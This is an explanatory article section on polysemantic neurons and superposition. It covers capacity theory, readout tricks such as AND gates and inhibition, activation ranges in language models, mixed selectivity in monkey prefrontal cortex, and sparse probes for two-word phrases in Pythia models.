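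### Signs, penalties and noise in ordinary networks

The hidden neurons in this model have no nonlinearity, so they can pass on negative activations. An ordinary ReLU neuron would turn the −1 for feature 2 into 0, the same activation as for an empty input. The smoother functions common in transformers let through only small negative values. Sharing by opposite sign is therefore unlikely to explain mixed neurons in most MLP layers or in InceptionV1. Features could still share a ReLU neuron by accident if later layers could tell them apart by context, which *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests studying as a separate case.

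The L1 penalty, which creates this network's privileged basis, is also unusual. Without it, rotating all the encodings together would leave the loss unchanged, as in the residual stream. Lecomte and his co-authors concede that few people train networks with such a penalty and that modern networks get their privileged bases mainly from other sources. They propose studying whether nonlinearities or layer normalization, a common step that rescales a layer's activations, lead to the same winner-take-all dynamic.

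Lecomte and colleagues name neural noise (random disturbances of the activations) as a second cause of incidental polysemanticity, and support this with theory and experiments. The copying network shows why the type of noise should matter. If we drop the penalty and add independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance to each hidden activation, the noise is distributed the same way in every direction. Rotating the encodings still makes no difference, so training doesn't favor putting a feature on a single neuron.

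Noise that is always either +0.1 or −0.1 does favour some directions. If a feature sits on one neuron with a weight of 1, the noise shifts it up or down by exactly 0.1. If the feature has weights of 0.1 on a hundred neurons, the shift is usually smaller but can occasionally be much larger, up to 1. Suppose the feature is absent and the sum for its output is −0.1. The noise can never push the output above zero if the feature is on one neuron, but it sometimes will if the feature is spread over a hundred. This type of noise can therefore favour single neurons, much as the L1 penalty does.

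Noise also makes sharing by opposite sign slightly useful in this network. If features 1 and 2 have separate neurons and only feature 1 is present, the sum for output 2 is 0, and noise pushes it above zero half the time. If they share a neuron with opposite signs, the sum is −1, and moderate noise has no effect on the output. So chance may decide which features share a neuron, but noise adds a small benefit to keeping them together. In networks with ReLUs in the hidden layer, noise also favours weights that keep neurons inactive on most inputs, because it can't get through a neuron whose weighted sum is well below zero.

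### Sharing because capacity is scarce

The usual explanation is based on which solution minimizes the loss, not on how training gets there. When a layer has too few neurons, the network can leave some features out or let them share neurons, and sharing is worthwhile if it reduces the error by more than the interference adds. Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks that compress and reconstruct their input. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a theory of how a network divides its dimensions among features.

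They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it takes up:

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature that is orthogonal to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features that share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three features in a plane at angles of 120 degrees have inner products of −1/2, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions, which is 1 for the pair and 2 for the three.

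The network has a fixed amount of capacity, and at the minimum of the loss, moving some from one feature to another can't lower the loss further. Features that share dimensions must therefore all benefit equally from a little more capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension if even the last bit of capacity helps more than this shared value, and none if even the first bit helps less. It is better to spread capacity over many features when each extra bit helps less than the one before. If each extra bit helps more, the loss is lower when some features get a full dimension and the others are dropped.

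Scherlis and colleagues calculated this exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. The task is to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, with fewer neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first part is the error from giving features the wrong weight, and the second is the error from interference. The kurtosis k, the average of xᵢ⁴, is large for features that are usually zero and occasionally far from it. When k is large, the first error counts for more, and the network can tolerate more interference. When k is below 3, the value for a normal distribution, sharing dimensions never lowers the total error, and the most important features get one dimension each.

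Sparsity raises the kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability p and its values are spread evenly around zero when it is present, the kurtosis k is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6 and reaches 18 at p = 0.1. If six such features with p = 0.1 share three dimensions and are equally important, each gets half a dimension. If one is at least 2.1 times as important as the others, it gets a dimension of its own, and if it is less than about 0.18 times as important, the network does not represent it. At a kurtosis of 3, both limits move to 1, so even a slight difference in importance gives that feature either a full dimension or none.

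Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with squaring, ReLU and GELU neurons (GELU is a smoother relative of ReLU). They found the same general pattern, with sharing only when features were sparse enough, but the form of sharing varied. In the squaring network, the shared features were spread over many neurons, and no rotation of the layer changed this. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, many features had a capacity close to 1/2. Scherlis and colleagues interpret these as pairs of features with opposite directions, and the right rotation would put each pair on a single neuron.

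### Telling the two causes apart

A neuron can end up with weights of 1 and −1 for two features either because neurons are scarce or by accident. When a layer has only one neuron for two sparse features, this arrangement makes good use of the single dimension, but when thousands of neurons are unused, it is left over from the initial weights. Shi and colleagues therefore hold that mixed responses alone are not enough to identify the cause.

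The two explanations imply different results as the layer gets wider. For 256 equally important sparse features, the capacity calculation gives each feature half a dimension in a layer of 128 neurons and a full dimension in a layer of 256, where sharing should stop. Accidental sharing should still affect about 64 of the 256 neurons, then decline gradually as the layer widens further. Training the same network at several widths would therefore be a good test in a toy model, where we know the number of features. In a language model nobody knows that number, and a wider layer might also represent features that the narrower one ignored, so any mixed neurons that remained could have either cause.

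*Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the cause of sharing can be identified from a network's final state alone or whether one also has to know what happened during training. In the copying network, the final state gives a strong clue. With 256 features and 256 neurons, the 64 shared neurons carry 128 features with a capacity of 1/2 each, and the other 128 features have a capacity of 1. The capacities add up to 192 out of a possible 256, and 64 neurons carry nothing. A network at the minimum described by Scherlis and colleagues would have used those empty neurons. In a real network, a researcher would need a fairly complete list of features to be sure that a neuron carried nothing. If the list had more features than the network had neurons, that would show that some sharing was unavoidable, but not why two particular features ended up on the same neuron.

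Neither explanation covers rotated codes, which Scherlis and colleagues set aside. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that researchers often overlook such cases and treat superposition and polysemanticity as synonyms.

The cause of the mixing matters for making networks easier to interpret. If neurons are scarce, separating the features requires a wider layer or reduces accuracy. If the mixing is accidental, a change to the training process might remove it without either drawback. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that their sum stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training for a few more steps. Each copy would then hopefully take over one feature. This is only a proposal, and success wouldn't prove that the mixing had been accidental, because the copy also gives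 the layer an extra neuron.

The copying network is a poor match for the car feature in InceptionV1. Its dynamics concentrate each feature on one neuron, whereas InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several. The capacity account at least allows for features spread over many shared neurons. But InceptionV1 had no L1 penalty of this kind to concentrate its features, so a different kind of accident could still explain why they share neurons.

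## How later layers tell apart features that share a neuron

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for both a cat and a car, and a later layer receives no other information about the image. The layer's output is some function g of that activation, so it is g(1) in both cases. Adding more layers or changing the nonlinearity changes g, but the outputs for the cat and the car are still equal.

The argument assumes that both features give the shared neuron exactly the same activation, and that no other neuron helps the later layer tell them apart. Either assumption can be false. In the copying network, for example, features that share a neuron activate it with opposite signs. An ordinary ReLU neuron has no negative activations, so the later layer has to use other neurons or differences in how strongly the shared one responds.

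A nonlinear readout also helps a great deal. Shi and colleagues point out that when two sparse features share one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. A decoder with a ReLU leaves almost none unexplained when the features are very rare.

### Using the context

Let a be the activation of the neuron for cats and cars, and let c be the activation of a context neuron, which is 1 in animal scenes and 0 elsewhere. Two neurons in the next layer can then separate the features:

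cat = ReLU(a + c − 1)
car = ReLU(a − c)

| Scene | a | c | Cat readout | Car readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in an animal scene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car in a street | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Animal scene without a cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Street without a car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cat readout is a logical AND, since it is active only if both a and c are. The car readout computes "a and not c". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses the cat readout's formula as the basic building block of much larger networks.

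The gate also works for weak features. In an animal scene, a cat of strength 0.4 gives a cat readout of 0.4 and a car readout of 0. A cat of strength 2 gives readouts of 2 and 1, so the network wrongly detects a car too. Weighting the context more heavily can prevent this. With ReLU(a + 3c − 3) for cat and ReLU(a − 3c) for car, the readouts are correct for any strength up to 3.

No choice of weights works when a cat and a car appear together. If the picture counts as an animal scene, a is 2 and c is 1. A single cat of strength 2 gives the same values, so the impossibility argument also applies to the pair (a, c). The heavier weights give a cat readout of 2 and a car readout of 0, so the network fails to detect the car and overestimates the cat's strength.

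The gate also fails when the context is misleading. A car parked in a field of cows gives a = 1 and c = 1, so the network detects a cat. If cars and cats are equally common, and all cats but only one car in twenty appear in animal scenes, then about one in 21 cat detections is really a car.

The cat readout depends on two neurons, although "cat" looks like a single-neuron feature here if we count only the neurons it has to activate. If a researcher sets the context neuron c to zero while the network processes a cat, the cat readout falls from 1 to 0 and the car readout rises from 0 to 1. Ablating the shared neuron also removes the cat signal completely.

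Whether this makes "cat" a distributed feature depends on what activates the context neuron, c. If c responds only to grass and fences, the cat doesn't affect it, and we can reasonably say that one neuron carries "cat" and another carries the context. Even when a single neuron carries a feature, as in this case, a later layer may need other neurons to recover it. If the cat itself helps to activate c, then "cat" has the direction (1, 1) and "car" has the direction (1, 0), so "cat" is a distributed feature that shares one of its neurons with "car". A real context neuron would probably respond to both the cat and its surroundings, because a cat is part of what makes a scene an animal scene.

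### Reading pairs of neurons

Features can also share neurons with different partners, as in the code that gives each of six features its own pair of four neurons. To read a feature on neurons i and j, a later layer can compute

ReLU(aᵢ + aⱼ − 1)

This is the AND formula again. If feature 1 is present alone, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0), and its readout is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The four features that share one neuron with it have readouts of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and feature 6, which shares none, has a readout of ReLU(−1) = 0. The same holds for every other feature, so the readout is exact as long as only one feature is present.

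The following table includes two cases with more than one feature. In the first, features 2 and 5 use separate pairs of neurons, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. In the second, features 2 and 4 share neuron 3.

| Feature | Neurons | Readout for feature 1 alone | Readout for features 2 and 5 | Readout for features 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
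| 4 | 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Features 2 and 5 together activate all four neurons, so all six readouts are 1 and four of them are false positives. No other readout could do better, because features 1 and 6 or features 3 and 4 would produce the same activations. Features 2 and 4 together produce two false positives, even though no other pair has the same activations, (1, 1, 2, 0). The layer contains enough information to identify this pair, but the readout doesn't use it.

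The cost of these errors depends on how often features occur together. If each of the six is present independently in 1% of inputs, two or more are present in about 0.15% of all inputs, or 2.5% of those with any feature at all. If each is present in 10% of inputs, the figures are about 11% and 24%. Elhage and colleagues make the same point by splitting the loss of a network according to the number of active features. If each of n features is absent with probability S, the loss is

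L = SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + (1 − S)²Sⁿ⁻²L₂ + …

where L₁ is the loss from all inputs with one active feature, L₂ the loss from those with two, and so on. As S approaches 1, the terms for two or more features become negligible next to L₁. Training then favours codes that work for one feature at a time, even if they fail badly for two.

The constant −1 in the readout is important for the same reason. When feature 1 is present alone, it contributes 1 to the sum for feature 2, and the constant brings this down to 0. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a general function of negative biases in their networks. The ReLU removes interference that makes a sum negative, and a negative bias makes small positive interference negative, so the ReLU removes that too.

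A network can learn a pair code without being designed to use one. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to copy ten features through five ReLU neurons. When each feature was present in at most 4% of inputs, the best solution assigned every feature to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. They showed only the lowest-loss network of the thousand they trained at each level of sparsity, so training can find this solution but may not usually do so. They also consider copying a poor test of ReLU neurons because the task doesn't require a nonlinearity.

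*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* gives a hypothetical example from vision. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A car neuron in a later layer can have a threshold high enough that it activates only when both A and B do. A clock activates only A, so the car neuron stays inactive. But a picture of a cat beside a dog could activate both neurons, and the network would then detect a car.

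Such false positives become smaller if each feature has more partners. Hänni and colleagues prove this for a harder task, in which a layer must compute the AND of every pair of features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, again with a bias of −1, so the neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are present. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, a later layer averages all the neurons connected to both.

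Suppose there are 20 such neurons, and two of them are also connected to feature 3. If features 1 and 3 are present but feature 2 is not, those two neurons have an activation of 1 and the other 18 have an activation of 0. The average is 0.1, whereas either of those two neurons alone would give 1. If all three features are present, the average is (18 × 1 + 2 × 2)/20 = 1.1, close to the correct value of 1. The required number of neurons eventually grows more slowly than the number of features.

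These results apply to features that are either 0 or 1, and only in the limit of very many features. When each input has its own neuron, the proof uses a width proportional to the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For 1,000 features, that power is about 5 million, ten times the number of neurons in the simple method. The theorem shows that sharing must eventually save neurons, but it doesn't show that sharing saves any in a layer of ordinary size.

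Hänni and colleagues also require that, for every input, a readout be within a small error of 1 if the feature is present and of 0 if it is absent. Readouts of 0.49 for "no cat" and 0.51 for "cat" would separate the two cases, but a later layer might be unable to combine the cat feature with others. They prove that when the gap between the two values can be arbitrarily small, a further MLP layer may fail to make the AND of two separable features separable.

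### Inhibition in the absolute-value network

The readout ReLU(aᵢ + aⱼ − 1) works only for features of strength 1. At strength 0.5, feature 1 brings its own sum to exactly 0, and the network misses it. At strength 2, the four features that share a neuron with it get false readouts of 1. Negative weights solve this problem. If k and l are the two neurons that the feature doesn't use, a later layer can compute

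ReLU((aᵢ + aⱼ − aₖ − aₗ)/2)

When only one feature is active, with any strength s, its readout is now s and the other five readouts are 0. The readouts are also exact for the twelve pairs of features that share a neuron. For example, features 2 and 4 together produce activations (1, 1, 2, 0), so each gets a readout of (1 + 2 − 1 − 0)/2 = 1, and the other four get 0.

Only the three pairs without a common neuron still fail. Each pair now shares by opposite sign, because each feature lowers the sum for the other. For example, when features 2 and 5 are equally strong, they cancel out, and the network detects nothing where it previously had four false positives.

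Elhage and colleagues found inhibition of this kind in a network trained to compute absolute values. They wanted to know whether a network can use shared neurons to compute something new as well as to store features. Each input xᵢ is usually 0 and otherwise lies anywhere between −1 and 1, and the correct output is its size without the sign. The network has one hidden layer:

h = ReLU(W₁x)
y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

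Computing |x| is easy with dedicated neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. For x = −0.6, they output 0 and 0.6, which add up to 0.6. A network with three features and six hidden neurons learned this solution.

They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 hidden neurons, enough to give only 20 features dedicated neurons. Each feature was 20% less important than the one before, so the 21st was about 1% as important as the first. When each feature was present in 30% of inputs, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed, and at 0.1%, all were highly mixed.

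Between these extremes, the same network contained both kinds of neuron. The most important features tended to have monosemantic neurons, while a smaller group of highly polysemantic neurons represented less important ones. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the primary feature, so a researcher who looked only at those activations would consider the neurons monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues see a resemblance to neurons in language models that appear to respond to one feature at high activations and to a mix of features at lower ones, though they call it only suggestive.

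They also read the weights of one network with a small amount of sharing to see how it kept features apart. Most neurons computed absolute values in the ordinary way. Four others formed two pairs, each with one shared neuron and one inhibiting neuron. In their example, the shared neuron has incoming weights of 2 and −½ and outgoing weights of ½ and 2:

h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

The neuron adds ½h to output 1 and 2h to output 2. For each feature, the product of the incoming and outgoing weights has size 1, so the feature reaches its own output at the right strength. But the interference is very unequal. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then h = 2, and output 2 receives 4 although it should be 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, then h = ½, and output 1 receives only 0.25.

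The inhibiting neuron cancels the large error. For illustration, let it compute ReLU(x₁) and have a weight of −5 to output 2. The contributions of these two neurons to the outputs, after the final ReLU, are:

| Input | Shared neuron | Output 1 | Output 2 without inhibition | Output 2 with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
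| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 |

When only x₁ is present, the sum for output 2 is 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. Making the inhibition stronger than necessary does no harm, because all negative sums become 0.

One inhibiting neuron is enough because the weights are unequal. With equal weights of 1 and −1, each feature would cause an error of 1 in the other's output. An inhibiting neuron for x₁ would remove one of these errors but leave the other at full size. With weights of 2 and −½, the remaining error is only 0.25, or 0.0625 when squared. However, the inhibition also means that a positive x₁ lowers the readout of a negative x₂. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂ in magnitude, as in the last row, the network loses feature 2 entirely. Inhibition therefore also depends on the features being sparse.

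This is strong evidence about one very small network, since Elhage and colleagues knew the features in advance and could read every weight. They could not explain a few of the remaining weights but believe these act as small conditional biases. The experiment doesn't show how often larger networks use the same arrangement.

### Activation levels

The shared neuron in this example can reach 2 for feature 1 but only 0.5 for feature 2. If the features occur one at a time, an activation above 0.5 must come from feature 1, so the level of activation is itself informative. Suppose that a cat always gives a neuron an activation of 1 and a car always gives it 2. A later layer can then compute

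car = ReLU(a − 1)
cat = ReLU(a) − 2ReLU(a − 1)

At a = 1 the cat readout is 1 and the car readout is 0, and at a = 2 the values are reversed. The cat readout needs two ReLU neurons because it has to rise and then fall as a increases. Like the unequal weights in the two-neuron code, this works only if each feature has a fixed strength.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that concepts in language models occupy different ranges of a neuron's activation. They recorded activations for labelled texts, such as news articles about world events, sports, business, or science and technology. Each neuron's activations within a class were roughly normally distributed, and the averages often differed between classes. One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B had moderate activations for texts about chips and processors, and higher ones for technology stories with a business element,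 such as subscription plans.

Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of a layer's hidden state, mostly from the second-to-last layer. These coordinates are not the MLP neurons discussed elsewhere in this article, and there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. They count a coordinate as polysemantic if it is among the 30% with the highest average absolute activation for more than one class. A coordinate that is always large would be in the top 30% for every class, and so count as polysemantic, even if it responded to none of them.

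The abstract describes the overlap between concepts as minimal, but measurements in the appendix give a more mixed picture. Haider and colleagues compared all pairs of classes within each dataset and calculated how much the activations of each pair overlapped:

| Model | Dataset | Pairs with less than 25% overlap | Pairs with more than 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encyclopedia topics | 85.9% | 3.8% |
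| BERT | News | 52.3% | 12.9% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-2 | Encyclopedia topics | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 | News | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Encyclopedia topics | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | News | 17.9% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |

The classes overlap little for BERT on encyclopedia topics and a lot for Llama on emotions. BERT and GPT-2 had extra training on these datasets, but Llama did not. Training a model to classify texts tends to separate the classes just before the output, so some of the separation in BERT and GPT-2 may come from the extra training. In GPT-2, the classes overlapped substantially in the early layers and began to separate at around the fifth or sixth of its twelve layers. Even late in the model, among the coordinates with high activations for all four news classes, coordinate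 480 separated the classes partly and coordinate 675 not at all.

Haider and colleagues also tested whether the ranges matter to the model's answers. For each class, they defined a coordinate's range as its average activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, and set the coordinate to zero only when its activation fell within that range. They compared this with setting the same coordinates to zero on every input. In GPT-2, they applied each method to half of the layer's coordinates. For news, zeroing them on every input lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points on the target class and 16 on the other classes. Zeroing them only within the ranges lowered it by 85 points on the target class and 6 on the others.

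The ranges were less selective in Llama. For encyclopedia topics, masking only the ranges lowered accuracy by 99 points on the target class and by 66 on the others, while full masking lowered accuracy on the others by 91. Overlapping distributions can explain this. If two classes have averages two standard deviations apart, a range of 2.5 standard deviations around one average also covers about 69% of the other class. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap prevents their method from fully separating the concepts.

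The smaller side effects are some evidence that different ranges matter for different classes, but part of the reduction may come from changing fewer activations. The researchers also chose the ranges and applied them from outside the model, so the results don't show that any later layer uses ranges this way.

A later layer could use small differences in activation by adding up many neurons, without relying on separate ranges within each one. Suppose a neuron's average activation for sports differs from its average for business by one standard deviation. The best threshold on that neuron is wrong about 31% of the time. If nine neurons have the same difference and vary independently, the averages of their sum differ by three standard deviations, and the error falls to about 7%. With 25 neurons it is below 1%. The concept is then a distributed feature, although each neuron seems to represent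 it with its own range.

### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several variables. Such neurons are common in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and working memory. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and the order in which they appeared. Depending on the version of the task, the monkeys then either judged whether a new sequence was the same or picked out the two pictures in the right order by looking at them.

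Many neurons responded to combinations of the first picture, the second picture and the version of the task. Rigotti and colleagues could decode each of these variables from the whole population, even after they removed every neuron's individual preference for that variable. They also estimated the dimensionality of the activity, a measure of how many combinations of task conditions a weighted sum can separate. It was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell sharply when they made errors. This correlation links diverse mixing to good performance, but something else, such as a lapse in attention, could have caused both the errors and the drop.

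A smaller task shows why mixing can help. Suppose an animal has to press a lever for picture B under rule 1 and for picture A under rule 2. Let x be 0 for picture A and 1 for picture B, and let r be 0 for rule 1 and 1 for rule 2. A readout neuron that computes ux + vr + b should be positive only when the animal has to press:

| Picture | Rule | x | r | Press? | Readout from x and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
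| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | b |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | u + b |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes | v + b |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | No | u + v + b |

The two "yes" rows and the two "no" rows both add up to u + v + 2b. This sum must be positive for the "yes" rows but not for the "no" rows, so no weights can satisfy both conditions. For the same reason, a code with separate neurons for colour and shape cannot pick out only black circles and white triangles.

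Neurons that mix the variables linearly don't remove the contradiction. If one neuron computes x + r and another computes 2x − r, any weighted sum of the two is still a weighted sum of x and r. A nonlinear neuron, n = ReLU(x + r − 1), solves the problem because it is active only for picture B under rule 2. The readout x + r − 2n is then 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four rows, as required.

When the neurons respond only to x, r or sums of them, their activity patterns for the four conditions are points in a plane. The nonlinear neuron moves one of the points out of the plane, so a flat boundary can separate any group of them from the rest. With two yes-or-no variables, there are 16 possible rules for when to press, and a weighted sum of the variables with a threshold can implement 14 of them. With three variables, it can implement only 104 of 256. If the neurons respond to enough different nonlinear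 combinations of the variables, a weighted sum of their activity with a threshold can implement every rule.

The mixing doesn't have to be carefully organised. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random weights already allows a later layer to read the AND of any two sparse features. To see why, imagine four neurons whose weights for features 1 and 2 are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The later layer adds the activations of neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracts those of the others, and halves the result:

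| Features present | Activations of the four neurons | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | (1 − 1 − 0 + 0)/2 = 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | (1 − 0 − 1 + 0)/2 = 0 |
| Both | 2, 0, 0, 0 | (2 − 0 − 0 + 0)/2 = 1 |

A wide random layer contains many neurons of all four types, so the same cancellation happens on average. Responses that look disordered in individual neurons can therefore be useful to a later layer, as Rigotti and colleagues claim for the prefrontal cortex.

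Mixed selectivity and superposition both produce neurons that are hard to interpret, but they solve different problems. Superposition saves dimensions, while the nonlinear neuron in the lever task adds one so that later neurons can combine the task's two variables. We could also treat "picture B under rule 2" as a single feature, as with the neuron for x + y.

Neuroscientists also disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes purely linear mixing as marginal in brain recordings. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both regions, though more in the prefrontal one. Limited nonlinear mixing might still be enough for many tasks, since the lever task needed only one nonlinear neuron.

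## Compound words in the early layers of Pythia

Researchers chose the features in the toy networks, so they knew what to look for. With a language model trained on ordinary text, they have to guess which features it represents and then search for them. Two-word phrases are a good place to start. A model receives "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase names a government programme that neither word describes. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to such phrases. Their results are the main evidence that the early layers of language models use polysemantic neurons to represent distributed features.

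### From tokens to phrases

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, proposed that early layers combine tokens into words, phrases and names, a process they called de-tokenization. They trained language models with up to 64 layers and looked at the texts that activated individual neurons most. One early neuron responded to the token "ing" in "Trending", which the model receives as "Trend" and "ing". Three others responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but not in English. Neurons in the middle layers seemed more abstract, such as one that responded to numbers only when they counted people. In the last layers, the process appeared to run in reverse. One neuron was active on the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers". Elhage and colleagues call this division by depth very preliminary.

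Elhage and colleagues trained models with an unusual nonlinearity, in which large activations suppress small ones. A feature with a strength of 4 on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature with a strength of 1 on each of four neurons shrinks to 0.25 on each. This makes training more likely to put features on single neurons. The change helped most in the early layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models. Perhaps ordinary models spread their phrase features over several mixed neurons.

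Phrases are good candidates for superposition because there are so many of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and even if very few of these are meaningful, the meaningful ones could easily outnumber the neurons in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point with people's full names, which take at least two tokens each. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and has probably learned about more people than that.

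Phrases of the same length also can't occur together, because an MLP layer processes each token position separately and only one two-token phrase can end at a given position. For example, "social security" and "prime factors" can't both end at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features. In alternating interference, only one of two features is present and the model has to identify which one. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the model has to distinguish them from one feature at double strength. Ordinary nonlinearities handle alternating interference much more easily, and it is the only kind that can arise between two-token phrases. Other features in the layer can occur together. "High school" and "junior high school" can end at the same token, and the layer may also represent the language of the text.

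A phrase is also either present or absent, and it is easy to detect. An attention head can copy information about "social" to the position of "security", where a neuron combines it with the current token using the AND formula from the previous section. The neuron's activation is then clearly higher for the phrase than for either word alone. French text is harder to detect because the model has to add up many small pieces of evidence, and interference from other features can look like one of them.

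### Probes that read a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations of phrases using k-sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to k of a layer's neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts a feature. With larger k, it measures how much other neurons improve the prediction.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 2,048 has about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. The quickest method calculates each neuron's average activation on texts with the feature, subtracts its average on texts without it, and keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. A much slower method, which searches for the provably best set, did about equally well. Across all the features in the study, one-neuron probes in the best layer had an average F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a neuron chosen at random. F1 combines precision P (the share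 of the probe's detections that are correct) and recall R (the share of true cases that it detects) as 2PR/(P + R).

The study used seven models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order:

| Model | Layers | Neurons in total | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 12,288 | 2,048 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 36,864 | 3,072 |
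| Pythia 410M | 24 | 98,304 | 4,096 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 131,072 | 8,192 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 196,608 | 8,192 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 327,680 | 10,240 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 524,288 | 16,384 |

The model names give the number of parameters, from 70 million to 6.9 billion. In these models, attention and MLP layers with the same number run in parallel, so the first MLP layer, layer 0, receives information only about the current token. Layer 1 is the earliest MLP layer that can respond to a phrase.

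To choose the phrases, Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common word pairs in a large collection of text. They removed pairs in which either word made the other too easy to predict, then picked 21 whose meaning differs clearly from that of the separate words. These include "credit card", "blood pressure", "side effects" and "prime factors". For each phrase they collected 2,000 short passages that end in it, 4,000 that end in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by a different word. The probe receives the activations at the last token.

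This design makes it hard to get a high score by recognising one word. A neuron that responds to every "security" finds all 2,000 cases of "social security" but also 4,000 others, so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.5. A neuron that responds to any word after "social" gets the same scores.

### "Social security" on three neurons

Many individual neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues recorded the same neurons on a much wider range of text, each responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model (70M.L1.N111) responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the beginning of "International Covenant".

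This neuron's strongest activations are misleading. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the top 20 examples were the token "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* (beauty). A researcher who looked only at those examples might call it a neuron for a German word stem. Elhage and colleagues judged their own neurons by their strong activations and later added a warning that a neuron can respond to one feature at high activations and to others at lower ones.

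Neuron 111 is probably not an exception. Gurnee and colleagues also show unrelated phrases that activate neuron 0 of layer 1 in each of the seven models. The lowest-numbered neuron is unlikely to be unusually mixed in all of them.

For "social security", they show three neurons in the same layer. Each responds to the phrase and mostly ignores passages that contain only one of the two words, but other inputs can activate each neuron even more strongly. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data. The following invented numbers show how this can work:

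| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Another phrase for neuron A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Another phrase for neuron B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Another phrase for neuron C | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

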